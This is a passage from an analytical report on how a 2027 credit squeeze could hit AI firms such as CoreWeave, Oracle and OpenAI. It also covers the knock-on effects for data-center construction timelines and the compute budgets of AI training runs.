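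Interest on CleanSpark's bonds comes to about $181 million a year, which the company expects to cover with rent from Meta. A similar developer with no tenant would have to find that money elsewhere, and lenders would probably charge it more. In October, lenders were already demanding concessions from developers with signed leases, so in a squeeze they might not finance buildings without tenants at all. This would hardly affect frontier labs at first, because they don't depend on unrented buildings.

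CoreWeave has plenty of customers but spends much more than they pay. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $3.66 billion, 168 percent more than a year earlier, as Dina (2026) reports in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*. But its interest costs of $846 million were four times its operating income, and it lost $709 million. *Who is paying for AI?* (Bahure, 2026) reports that its debt rose from less than $30 billion in May to $46.9 billion at the end of September.

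CoreWeave's operations generated $1.98 billion of cash in the quarter, after counting $2.13 billion that customers paid in advance. Without those payments, its operating cash flow would have been slightly negative. It spent $9.4 billion on equipment, leaving it about $7.5 billion short. The shortfall had been $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $5.7 billion in the second, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*.

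At the third-quarter rate, CoreWeave would need about $30 billion in 2027. Its finance chief has ruled out new unsecured debt at the parent company through 2027 at current yields, and expects less than $5 billion of new parent-level debt of any kind. Customers should pay about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits between November and February. Even if all of those payments counted toward 2027 and the parent borrowed the full $5 billion, CoreWeave would still need around $16 billion from other loans and share sales.

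CoreWeave's best source of funding is probably loans secured on customer contracts. It is planning one that it expects to be rated investment grade, with an interest rate of 7 to 7.5 percent, about half the yield on its junk bonds. Borrowing $10 billion this way instead of through junk bonds would save it at least $700 million a year. Lenders accept the lower rate because they can rely on a dependable customer's payments to repay the loan.

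Lenders can claim against CoreWeave as a whole for $41.6 billion of its existing debt, so a problem with one large customer could threaten the entire company. CoreWeave also has $132.5 billion of contracted future revenue, but it can collect most of that only after it opens more data centers. It is using only about 1.7 GW of the more than 4.6 GW of power it has contracted.

Prepayments work well as long as compute is scarce. CoreWeave raised its prices by about 25 percent in July and another 10 percent later in the quarter, and it charged 30 to 50 percent more for older chips than in the spring. Customers were willing to pay early to secure capacity. If rents keep falling as they did in early December, CoreWeave will earn less from new short-term contracts, and customers will have less reason to pay in advance. A lab short of cash might be unable to prepay.

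### Smaller labs

A small lab without a rich parent company has to keep selling shares, because lenders would have few other ways to get their money back if its revenue disappointed. But it needs much less money than OpenAI, so a single investor can rescue it. This makes it hard to predict the order in which individual labs would be affected, though many would probably run into trouble soon after the neoclouds.

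Nvidia intends its $500 billion lending plan partly for AI startups, some of which have struggled to finance chips and data centers. But IEEE ComSoc notes that Nvidia and its six financial partners have announced only memorandums of understanding. Startups can't count on that money until lenders commit it.

xAI is better protected because it belongs to SpaceX, which also earns money from rockets, satellite internet and renting computing to Anthropic. Even so, credit traders treat SpaceX's debt like junk despite its investment-grade rating, according to Scott (2026), in *Credit Markets Brand Oracle (NYSE*. They treat Oracle's the same way.

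### Oracle

Oracle's profitable software business can't pay for all the data centers the company is building. Oracle burned nearly $24 billion in the fiscal year that ended in May 2026, and the rating agency S&P estimates that this could grow to $42 billion, according to *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade* (Stanciuc, 2026). S&P also raised its forecast of Oracle's 2027 capital expenditure from $60 billion to $95 billion.

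Even the new forecast may be too low. Oracle spent $28.5 billion in the first quarter of its fiscal year alone, according to 中财网's *Oracle AI烧钱债务危机警报 CDS飙至历史高位* (2026), a Chinese financial report. Its free cash flow was minus $5.4 billion. That implies an unusually large operating cash flow of about $23 billion, so customers may have paid a lot in advance. Oracle's management expects free cash flow to turn positive only in the second half of fiscal 2028, which begins in December 2027, so the company will probably need outside money for nearly all of calendar 2027.

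Oracle had $125.3 billion of debt at the start of December and had signed $288 billion of data center leases that hadn't begun. No stronger company guarantees these obligations, and Oracle depends on OpenAI for much of the income to pay them. *AI Patient Zero* (Dubitsky, 2026), a highly critical analysis of Oracle's finances, says OpenAI accounts for about 45 percent, or roughly $300 billion, of Oracle's $664 billion of contracted revenue. S&P called OpenAI a key credit risk when it downgraded Oracle in July, according to a Chinese report by 华尔街见闻, *标普下调甲骨文债券评级，点名OpenAI为“信用风险”* (2026).

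That downgrade left Oracle one notch above junk at S&P. Moody's rates it two notches above junk, with a negative outlook, and gave the same rating to $10 billion of notes Oracle was planning in November, according to 东方财富网's *穆迪确认甲骨文“Baa2”高级无担保债务评级 维持负面展望* (2026).

S&P acknowledges that Oracle's finances aren't investment-grade today, but it has kept the investment-grade rating because it expects Oracle's contracts to produce cash in their third to fifth years. In *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*, Koharki (2026), an accounting professor at Purdue, argues that S&P's forecasts are inconsistent. S&P expects Oracle's debt to rise 412 percent between 2022 and 2028 but its interest costs to rise only 271 percent. For both to be true, the average interest rate on the debt would have to fall by about 28 percent. Timing could explain some of the difference,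 since Oracle pays only part of a year's interest on new debt in the year it borrows. But its borrowing costs have been rising.

On December 4, Oracle's bonds due in 2031 yielded as much as 8.47 percent, according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*, a summary of a Reuters story. In November, CoreWeave, which has a lower credit rating, hoped to pay about 1 to 1.5 percentage points less than that on its contract-backed loan. Although the rates come from different weeks and different kinds of debt, they suggest that lenders can value a contract with a dependable customer more than an investment-grade rating.

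Investors can also insure against a default by buying credit default swaps. On December 4, insuring Oracle's debt for five years cost a record 3.85 percent a year, up from about 2 percent in July and 0.4 percent at the beginning of 2025. Oracle's shares fell 7.8 percent the same day, after reports that OpenAI had missed its fourth-quarter revenue goal by nearly 20 percent.

The price of the insurance gives a rough probability of default. If lenders would recover 40 percent of their money in a default, the probability over five years is about 1 − e^(−5s/0.6), where s is the yearly price. CoreWeave's price in May was 6.65 percent, which implies about a 42 percent chance, as Bahure found. Oracle's price in December implies about 27 percent. Both figures probably overstate the chance of default, because the price also includes the sellers' profit for taking the risk.

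Oracle could afford somewhat higher interest. An extra percentage point on $42 billion of new debt would cost it $420 million a year. A downgrade to junk would do more damage, because some institutional investors can own only investment-grade bonds and would have to sell. Oracle had $117 billion of bonds in the main American investment-grade index in July. That is more than twice the $55 billion of AI junk bonds that companies had sold in 2026 by early October, so a downgrade could also make it harder for neoclouds to sell their own bonds.

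A Morgan Stanley analyst said in July that such a downgrade wasn't imminent, partly because Oracle could raise money by selling shares, according to the Chinese news report *AI信贷市场已现“恐慌迹象”？甲骨文五年期CDS创下历史新高* (财联社, 2026). Selling shares has become less attractive. Oracle's share price had fallen 47 percent in 2026 by the start of December, so the company would have to sell almost twice as many shares to raise the same amount as in January.

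Oracle would be affected after the neoclouds because it has software profits, can still sell investment-grade bonds, and could cancel some projects it hasn't started. It would be affected before OpenAI because it has to borrow throughout 2027, while OpenAI can spend money it raised in 2026.

### OpenAI and the companies it pays

OpenAI's position depends on revenue it hasn't earned yet. In July, Wallstreetcn reported that SoftBank had cut a planned loan secured by its OpenAI shares from $10 billion to $6 billion because lenders found OpenAI difficult to value. OpenAI can still sell shares directly to investors, but SoftBank's experience suggests that OpenAI's backers would have trouble borrowing against their shares in a squeeze.

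OpenAI's size makes this a problem for its suppliers too. In May, Bahure counted about $1.15 trillion of OpenAI commitments over the next decade. Broadcom ($350 billion), Oracle ($300 billion) and Microsoft ($250 billion) would receive more than three-quarters of that.

Microsoft disclosed $24.1 billion of sales to OpenAI in the year that ended in June 2026. IEEE ComSoc reports outside estimates that this was 50 to 70 percent of Microsoft's AI revenue, so the total was probably $34–48 billion. OpenAI's own revenue over the same twelve months was probably a little over $20 billion, judging from its annual totals. Microsoft apparently received more from OpenAI than OpenAI received from all its customers, so investors had to cover the difference and the rest of OpenAI's costs.

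Google depends on the same two labs. UBS estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic would account for 48 percent of Google Cloud's revenue in 2027, according to a passage by Zitron that IEEE ComSoc quotes. Meta mainly uses its data centers itself, so a lab's failure wouldn't take away much of its revenue, though it could affect Meta's borrowing costs and the value of its buildings.

The four richest hyperscalers could survive the loss of a large customer. Bahure lists their credit ratings as AAA for Microsoft, AA+ for Alphabet, AA for Amazon and AA− for Meta. Microsoft's total revenue is more than ten times what OpenAI pays it. S&P thinks Amazon, Google and Microsoft could use idle capacity for their own work, although it expects OpenAI's collapse would still hurt them badly. Oracle has much less other work to run in an empty data center.

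Nvidia and Broadcom also have profitable businesses, but they would lose orders as soon as their customers couldn't borrow, well before they had to pay out on their guarantees. Broadcom's backstop would cost it nothing as long as Anthropic kept paying. Nvidia has invested $30 billion in OpenAI, and that stake could lose much of its value if OpenAI struggled to raise money.

### What would change the order

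This ranking assumes that lenders become cautious while demand for compute stays strong. If demand weakened first, Anthropic and the chip suppliers would be affected sooner, because Anthropic's revenue and Nvidia's orders would slow. If share prices collapsed but lenders kept lending, smaller labs and OpenAI would have more trouble than CoreWeave, because they rely more on selling shares.

New deals could also quickly change who would be affected first. A developer that signed Meta as a tenant, or obtained a backstop from Google, would no longer be among the most exposed. A $40 billion investment in OpenAI early in 2027 would help Oracle, since OpenAI would probably use much of the money to pay Oracle. But if S&P and Moody's both cut Oracle's credit rating to junk, Oracle might have to reduce its plans before CoreWeave did.

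### How a missed payment would spread

Suppose a lab rents 1 GW from a cloud company for $10 billion a year. The cloud company leases the chips from an SPV for $5.9 billion, rents the building for $1.6 billion and spends $0.9 billion on electricity and other running costs. It keeps the remaining $1.6 billion. The SPV bought the chips for $28 billion and borrowed $24 billion of that at 7 percent, to be repaid over five years.

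After two years, the lab misses a quarterly payment of $2.5 billion, but the cloud company still has to pay about $2.1 billion that quarter. Microsoft could easily pay that from its free cash flow. CoreWeave had operating income of only $207 million and more debt than it could comfortably afford, so it would soon need money from another customer or lender.

If the cloud company stops paying, the SPV has no other income and misses its own loan payment. It still owes about $15.4 billion. The lenders can seize and sell the chips, but they may recover more by leaving them in the building and finding another tenant. If the new tenant pays $8.4 billion a year, the lenders and the landlord still get everything they are owed, and only the cloud company's profit disappears. If it pays $7 billion, the lenders and the landlord together get $1.4 billion a year less than they are owed.

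A single default would therefore do little harm while compute was scarce. Selling the chips could be much worse for the lenders. If the chips fetched half their original price, the lenders would get $14 billion and lose $1.4 billion. At 30 percent, they would get $8.4 billion and lose $7 billion, about 45 percent of what they were owed.

Used chips would probably sell for a low price if several labs were in trouble at once or a much better chip had just come out. Other lenders' collateral would then be worth less, and neoclouds would have to charge less as their contracts expired. Nvidia would lose orders to sellers of used chips. Lenders that had lost money would have less to put into new projects, even those whose tenants were paying on time. A backstop could keep the damage from spreading this far, provided the guarantor could pay.

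OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, depends on a similar chain of companies. Crusoe builds the data centers, Oracle leases them and OpenAI uses them. *Concentration Risk* (Zitron, 2026) reports that at most four of the eight buildings were working in September. If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would have to find another use for the finished buildings or keep paying for them while they sat empty. Crusoe might have to complete the others for a tenant that no longer wanted them.

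Companies would have more time to negotiate in a real default than in this example. Suppliers might accept lower payments or wait a few months, and investors might put in more money to protect their earlier investments. But each company could wait only if its own lenders allowed it.

### Would a bust strengthen the largest companies?

Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a bust like those of the American railroads could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Mallaby also expects that if OpenAI runs out of money, a richer company will take it over.

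U.S. railroads went through three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896, according to Fortune (2026). Many lines went bankrupt after a financial panic in 1873, and J.P. Morgan's syndicate later reorganized some of them. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* reports that seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the country's track mileage by the early 1900s.

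The railroad consolidation took about thirty years, so it isn't good evidence that takeovers would follow quickly in 2027. Railroad track also lasts much longer than AI chips. The chips a buyer got from a failed neocloud in 2027 might be obsolete by 2030. The power contracts and grid connections would be worth more, especially to a hyperscaler with customers waiting.

Small companies would be the easiest to acquire. In *After the AI Crash*, Ramzanali (2026) expects some neoclouds and data center builders to go out of business if a bust is confined to the AI industry. A hyperscaler could buy their sites cheaply without taking on obligations nearly as large as OpenAI's.

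Buying OpenAI would be much harder. A buyer of the whole company would take on its contracts, including a reported $750 billion in compute spending commitments through 2030. The buyer might prefer to hire the researchers and license the models, leaving suppliers such as Oracle with much of the loss. Microsoft would have more reason to buy the company outright, because it could keep its largest AI customer and use the computing OpenAI had promised to pay for.

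The largest companies would also have problems. Ramzanali expects a bust to make borrowing harder and more expensive for hyperscalers, and to lead them to cut construction and research. Hyperscalers also own stakes in the labs and would lose money if those stakes fell in value. Amazon's free cash flow is already negative, so it might not want to finance a huge acquisition while lenders were becoming cautious. Anthropic, with about $249 billion in cash, could compete with the hyperscalers for cheap capacity and for staff leaving other labs.

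Regulators might block a takeover that gave one company too much control over both AI models and computing. But Baer and Wheeler, in *Too little, too late*, argue that after-the-fact antitrust enforcement is too slow for technology markets. Regulators might also be reluctant to stop a sale if the seller would otherwise go bankrupt. Ramzanali proposes separating the companies that make AI models from those that own data centers, and turning abandoned data centers into a public cloud. Both ideas would need action from Congress, so they are unlikely to affect a takeover in 2027.

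The government could instead support struggling companies. Sherer's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* urges lawmakers to prepare to refuse bailout requests. A bailout might keep a weak lab independent, but it could also protect the large companies that had lent to it or invested in it.

The dot-com crash shows that a bust can also make room for new companies. Ramzanali notes that 4,800 of the estimated 7,000 to 10,000 internet companies founded around the turn of the century had disappeared by mid-2003. Google, still a private company at the time, became one of the largest in the industry. Princeton CITP doubts that an AI bust would spread benefits as widely as earlier busts did, but thinks open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, might help new companies build on the work of failed ones.

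The hyperscalers would probably gain a larger share of compute, because they could keep building while others stopped. They might not end up owning the leading labs, though. Anthropic has enough cash to stay independent through 2027, and OpenAI would need to sell itself only if it lost the confidence of a great many investors.

### What it would mean for Chinese labs

A squeeze on American companies would help Chinese labs keep up, but it would do little to increase their compute. They don't rely on American junk bonds or on loans backed by Broadcom, and access to advanced chips limits them more than money does. Used chips might become cheaper in the United States, but export controls would still restrict which ones Chinese companies could buy.

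Chinese competition could also help cause a squeeze. When the Chinese lab Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, investors worried that it would take business from OpenAI and make American data centers less profitable. 赵's *AI风向标！甲骨文债券CDS升至历史新高* reports that the cost of insuring Oracle's debt rose to a record that Friday, and 财联社 reports that it rose again the following Monday. S&P had downgraded Oracle about a week earlier, so the model was probably only part of the reason. If cheap Chinese models forced American labs to cut prices, the labs would have less revenue to pay for computing, and their lenders would have more reason to be cautious.

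## What would happen to data-center timelines?

If lenders pulled back in 2027, most of the data centers due that year would still open, because their owners have already raised the money for the buildings. Developers would start fewer new projects, which would mainly reduce the number of data centers opening in 2029. But companies pay for chips last, and chips make up most of the cost, so a squeeze could also leave some finished buildings empty within months.

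### How long a campus takes

*Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, SemiAnalysis, 2026) reports that a data center can take more than four years from land purchase to delivery. Construction often takes less than half of that time. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) gives a typical building time of 12 to 18 months, citing the research firm Sightline Climate. Epoch AI's records show a wider range, from just over a year to about 3.6 years between the start of construction and operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026).

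The table divides the $41 billion cost of a 1 GW campus among the stages, using Van Nieuwerburgh's prices. Some of the stages overlap.

| Stage | Typical time | Cost for 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Site and power | Several years for a grid connection, 7–10 years in some cities | About $2 billion, plus land |
| Permits | Months, or more than a year if regulators object | Small |
| Financing | Usually complete before construction starts | Fees and interest |
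| Construction | 12–18 months | About $11 billion |
| Chips and networking | About 5 months from finished roof to first operation | About $28 billion |
| Switching on | In phases, from a few months to more than two years | Mostly staff and electricity |

Developers spend little in the early stages, but that spending largely determines when a campus can open. Several large makers of electrical equipment have sold their main products three to four years ahead. Knuhtsen and colleagues have heard that buyers of on-site power systems now routinely pay 10 to 15 percent in advance to hold a place in the queue, or $100–150 million on a $1 billion order. A developer that couldn't find this money in 2027 might lose equipment it needed in 2030.

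The money for the building comes next. The five Google-backed projects for Anthropic raised their $15.2 billion of debt before construction began, according to Epoch AI. Lenders to Anthropic's chip vehicle, by contrast, pay out in stages as the racks arrive. Epoch AI normally assumes 150 days between the completion of a roof and first operation, the usual time to fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network.

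Large campuses open one building at a time. In Epoch AI's September 2026 schedule, Anthropic's computing capacity at Lake Mariner rises from 42 MW in May 2026 to 210 MW by the end of October and 378 MW by March 2027. An owner that runs short of money partway through can therefore keep the finished buildings running and postpone the others.

### Why the loss would appear in 2029

A hypothetical example shows the delay between funding and capacity. Every campus takes two years to build, and lenders pull back at the start of 2027. Builders had planned to start 22 GW that year but can start only 8 GW. As a result, 14 GW less capacity than planned opens in 2029.

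| Year | Planned starts (GW) | Starts with a squeeze (GW) | Planned openings (GW) | Openings with a squeeze (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10 | 10 | | |
| 2026 | 15 | 15 | | |
| 2027 | 22 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| 2028 | | | 15 | 15 |
| 2029 | | | 22 | 8 |

A squeeze wouldn't change data-center openings in 2027 and 2028. If 20 GW was already operating at the end of 2026, capacity would grow to 45 GW by the end of 2028 either way. The squeeze would lower growth in 2029 from 49 percent to 18 percent, leaving capacity at 53 GW instead of 67 GW at the end of that year, about 21 percent less.

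If lenders returned in 2028 and builders started 22 GW that year, capacity would pass 67 GW around August 2030, about eight months late. A two-year squeeze would do more than twice as much damage if builders had planned to start more than 22 GW in the second year.

Not every campus takes two years to build. Losses from one-year builds would begin in 2028, while losses from the slowest builds wouldn't appear until 2030 or 2031. Ordinary delays would also spread out the loss. If 60 percent of campuses opened on time and the rest a year late, the missing 14 GW would be split between 2029 (8.4 GW) and 2030 (5.6 GW).

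The example also assumes that money is the binding constraint. If a shortage of electrical transformers would have limited 2027 starts to 15 GW anyway, the squeeze would reduce starts by 7 GW, not 14.

### Finished buildings without chips

Canceling a new campus saves little cash in the first year. The building and power supply for 1 GW cost about $13 billion, spread over two years of construction, and most of the $28 billion for equipment is due near the end. To save $28 billion in 2027, a company would have to either cancel more than 4 GW of new starts or postpone the chips for a single gigawatt that was nearly finished. A company desperate for cash would probably postpone the chips.

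A squeeze could reduce capacity long before 2029 by leaving finished buildings without equipment. In the invented example, the 15 GW of campuses that open in 2028 need about $420 billion of equipment. If their owners could raise only two-thirds of that, 5 GW of buildings would stand empty. Some of the campuses due in late 2027 could also be short of chips, because their owners wouldn't yet have paid for the chips when lending stopped.

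Owners and lenders would have good reasons to avoid leaving finished buildings empty. Once a building exists, spending another $28 billion on equipment lets the owner collect the full rent. At an interest rate of 10 percent, financing the equipment would cost about $7.4 billion a year, and electricity and other running costs would add about $0.9 billion. Rent of $10 billion a year from a lab would cover both and leave $1.7 billion, so even an expensive loan would be worth taking at that stage. Many buildings would stay empty only if lenders refused to lend at any reasonable rate, or if rents had fallen below about $8 billion a year.

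The risk also depends on who buys the equipment. Hyperscalers mostly use their own money, so the largest could finish their campuses by cutting other spending, such as share buybacks, but neoclouds and Oracle have less to cut.

### How much is already under construction?

In late November 2026, Epoch AI counted 15.7 GW of computing capacity at 99 large AI data centers, most of them in the United States. Including cooling and other overhead, the sites could draw 20.4 GW. Estimates of future growth cover different things and vary greatly.

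| Status | GW | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Operating | 15.7 | Computing capacity at the 99 AI sites |
| Under construction | 66 | All kinds of data centers in North America, August 2026 |
| Identified by Synergy Research | 45 | Future computing capacity at large US data centers |
| Waiting for a grid connection | More than 1,000 | All large US electricity users, mostly speculative |

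The 66 GW figure comes from the property company JLL. Steele (2026), in *Data center demand exceeds expectations as H1 2026 absorption hits record*, reports that customers have already committed to 95 percent of that capacity. JLL's figure is much higher than the 36 GW in Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft, partly because it includes Canada and several more months of construction starts. It is also more than a third of the 183 GW that Van Nieuwerburgh expects by 2032. The Synergy figure, from Data Center Frontier's *Reports*, is lower than JLL's even though it includes projects that haven't started, so the two firms must define capacity differently.

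Epoch AI's schedule is more useful for judging 2027 and 2028 because it gives dates for individual sites. Its entries add up to about 7 GW of new computing capacity in 2027 and 12 GW in 2028. The real totals will be higher. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that its database covered 44 percent of the world's AI compute in September, though it probably covers a larger share of the biggest new campuses.

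### How much of it has funding?

Companies don't publish what share of their planned capacity is funded, but construction schedules allow a rough estimate. For the 7 GW due in 2027, nearly all the money for buildings must already be in place. A building that takes 12 to 18 months to complete must be under construction by the end of 2026 to open by December 2027, and lenders rarely let a developer start without a loan or enough of its own cash.

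The 12 GW due in 2028 is less certain. Nearly 8 GW of it is at campuses that are already operating, are due to open their first buildings before then, or, like Meta's Hyperion, have raised most of their construction money. The other 4.5 GW is at four OpenAI sites in New Mexico, Texas, Wisconsin and Michigan. Epoch AI lists all four for December 31, 2028, which looks more like a placeholder than a construction schedule. The New Mexico site apparently has a loan. Roughly 65 to 80 percent of the buildings due in 2028 may therefore have funding, or less if the owners of existing campuses haven't yet raised money for later phases.

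Far less of the money for chips is certain. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, equipment for the capacity due in both years would cost about $650 billion. The three large chip deals announced so far, two for Anthropic and one for SpaceX, total about $138 billion, roughly a fifth of that. Some of this money pays for chips delivered in 2026. Most of the rest has to come from hyperscalers' profits and bonds. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta could manage that sum, since they planned to spend more than $700 billion in 2026 alone.

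Oracle is a larger problem in 2028 than in 2027. Epoch AI lists it as the owner of only 0.4 GW of the new capacity due in 2027 but 4.6 GW of the capacity due in 2028, all for OpenAI. More than a third of the 2028 total depends on Oracle, the weakest of the five hyperscalers, and on OpenAI, which needs its revenue to triple.

A data center may still need new financing after it opens, because developers usually replace construction loans with longer-term debt. Steele expects lenders to provide more than $700 billion of this debt by early 2029. If an owner couldn't refinance, it might have to sell the building or give it to the lenders, but the computers would probably keep running.

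### Three large sites

Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana has funding for its buildings but still needs chips. Epoch AI expects it to have 1,676 MW of computing capacity at the start of 2028. In the March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh describes a $30 billion project of about 2 GW. At his prices, the buildings and power for 2 GW would cost $26 billion and the equipment another $56 billion. The $30 billion is therefore probably enough to build Hyperion but not to fill it with equipment. Meta will have to buy most of that equipment in 2027, when S&P expects the hyperscalers to be spending more than they bring in.

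Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin is easier to expand gradually. It had 369 MW in April 2026, and Epoch AI expects 737 MW in February 2027 and 2,263 MW in May 2028. Microsoft has the strongest finances of the hyperscalers, so a squeeze alone is unlikely to stop the expansion. If Microsoft needed cash for something else, it could delay the later buildings and keep using the earlier ones.

The New Mexico campus that Oracle plans to rent for OpenAI shows that a project can have money and still be years late. It seems to be the site behind the disputed $18 billion loan that made banks more cautious. The developer, STACK, planned two gas power plants, each designed to emit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the level that would trigger a stricter review. State regulators found that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. In April 2026 Oracle switched to fuel cells, which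 pollute much less but still need a new gas pipeline. The state refused to let the pipeline cross state land, and federal regulators opened a full review in May. Oracle said in June that it would deliver capacity in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect no power there until 2029.

Sites further along have kept closer to schedule. In September, Epoch AI expected Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana to reach 1,037 MW by late October, and it did. OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, had 824 MW in late November, compared with an expected 843 MW. Meta's Prometheus campus was further behind, at 676 MW instead of 785 MW. The autumn's trouble in credit markets probably contributed little to these shortfalls, since the owners had raised the money long before.

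Growth in the size of the largest site could slow even without a squeeze. The record for electric power capacity at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, the largest site would have about 3.4 GW at the start of 2028, but Epoch AI expects the largest to have only half that by then.

### What else delays data centers

Many projects will be late even if money is plentiful. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) forecasts that only 50 to 60 percent of the capacity scheduled for the next one to two years will open on time. Futurism's *Cancel Culture* cites Sightline figures showing that builders had started building only 6.3 GW of the 21.5 GW announced for 2027 in the United States.

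Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis consider Sightline's numbers far too pessimistic. They say its list contains too many speculative projects, and that two hyperscalers alone were building more than the 5 GW Sightline had found under construction for 2026. Their forecast for hyperscalers' self-built capacity at the end of 2026 changed by only about 1 percent in six months. SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts, so it has an interest in criticizing free ones, but its forecast of 1.7 GW for CoreWeave at the end of 2026 matched the company's guidance. Both firms can be right about different projects. Most projects with land, power and permits open roughly when SemiAnalysis expects, and many of the others never open.

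Announced projects are therefore a poor baseline for measuring a squeeze. If 10 GW of a scheduled 20 GW would have missed its opening date anyway, a lack of money could have caused only a shortfall below the remaining 10 GW.

Power is the most common obstacle. Grid connections can take so long that many developers now plan their own gas plants. Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming* (2026) reports that plans for on-site gas power at data centers roughly doubled in the first half of 2026, to 189 GW. Much of that may never be built, because turbines are scarce. The permit application for the New Mexico campus made the choice of turbines depend on which ones the developer could buy.

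Equipment can delay a site that already has power. One small part of a large transformer, the bushing for its tap changer, takes three to five years to arrive. Hitachi Energy announced a new transformer plant in Virginia in September 2025 but doesn't expect to open it until 2028. TechRadar's *If one piece of your supply chain is delayed* lists the global chip shortage among the main causes of delays in 2026.

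Inexperience also adds months. DataOne, which is building a campus in New Jersey for the neocloud Nebius, planned to deliver its first 50 MW in four months. Late equipment and slow installation stretched that to ten or eleven, which was still fast for the industry. Skilled workers are also scarce. In a 2026 Uptime Institute survey, 53 percent of data center operators had trouble finding qualified staff, up from 46 percent in 2025.

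Local opposition is growing quickly. Steele reports that 79 percent of Americans support US leadership in AI but only 14 percent support a data center in their own community. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures that would restrict data centers. They sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

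These votes will probably have little effect on openings in 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues found that earlier local bans mostly covered places where nobody was building. Maine's legislature passed a statewide ban, which the governor vetoed, in a state where developers had planned less than 5 MW. The November votes could matter more for projects that haven't started, which are also the most exposed to a squeeze. If few campuses open in 2029, it may be hard to tell how much of the shortfall was due to lenders and how much to voters.

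### Who could use what others cancel?

Total capacity would fall by less than the capacity of the canceled projects, because the firms still building could use some of what the others gave up. Equipment is the easiest to pass on. When a customer drops an order for transformers or turbines, the manufacturer moves the next buyer up. If a neocloud canceled chips due in late 2027, Nvidia could sell them to Microsoft, which might otherwise have waited until 2028 for them.

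Microsoft has already benefited from other companies dropping a planned expansion. In March 2026, Oracle and OpenAI ended plans to expand the Abilene campus. Epoch AI now lists Microsoft as the user of that expansion, with 336 MW due in September 2027 and 672 MW by November. Most of the capacity may still open on a similar schedule despite the change of user.

Power is harder to transfer, because a company building in Ohio can't use a grid connection in Texas. A buyer usually has to take over the site, along with its permits and any promises to the local community. That could still be attractive. CBRE's *Midyear Outlook* says developers now expect to deliver new projects after 2028, so a company that wants capacity sooner has few other options. If it bought a site with power and permits in 2027, it could skip the slowest stages and open a campus in 2029.

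But many cancellations would free nothing useful. By April 2026, developers and other large users had asked to connect more than 410 GW to the main Texas grid, almost five times its record demand. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider 311 GW of that to be "phantom" data centers, which have usually ordered no equipment and reserved no chips. If these projects withdrew, the queue for grid studies would shorten, which might help serious developers a few years later but wouldn't provide any power in 2027.

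## What would happen to training runs?

A lab that couldn't increase its spending in 2027 would probably still train a larger model that year. Final training runs take a small share of its compute, so the lab could give them more. It couldn't do this again in 2028, because a run on the usual trend would then need more compute than the lab had for all its research. The lab would cut experiments most, since they take up most of the research budget and earn nothing until they improve a later model.

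### How fast training runs have grown

The compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a likely range of four to six times, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The cost of a training run has grown more slowly, by about 3.5 times a year, because chips have improved. Since 2023, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more compute each year. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, close to the fivefold estimate, although the estimates don't all cover the same years.

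Researchers measure a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform. xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which made it the largest run known to Epoch AI at the time of that estimate. Denain and Wu convert FLOP into dollars with this formula:

cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is the most FLOP a chip can perform in a second, and utilization is the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice. For Nvidia's H800 chip, Denain and Wu use a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second and a rental price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. At $2 an hour and 25 percent utilization, a training run the size of Grok 4's would need about 560 million chip-hours and cost $1.1 billion. A cluster of 100,000 chips would take nearly eight months to finish it.

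Labs have also made runs bigger by letting them last longer. Epoch AI found that training time has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, but it sees little economic sense in runs longer than about nine months, because a lab that started later could use better chips and methods. On the current trend, the longest runs will reach nine months around 2027, with a likely range of 2025 to 2029. A lab that is short of chips in 2027 may not be able to compensate by training for longer.

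### How labs divide their compute

Companies rarely disclose how much of their research compute goes to final training runs. Denain and Wu give estimates for three companies, including two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, that published their research costs before listing in Hong Kong in January 2026.

| Company | Period | Research compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
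| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The shares are uncertain because Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of each final run. About 40 percent of MiniMax's total comes from one video model, Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share would be about 12 percent, close to the others. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the calculations than of the spending, because experiments more often leave chips idle while researchers fix errors or wait for the next test.

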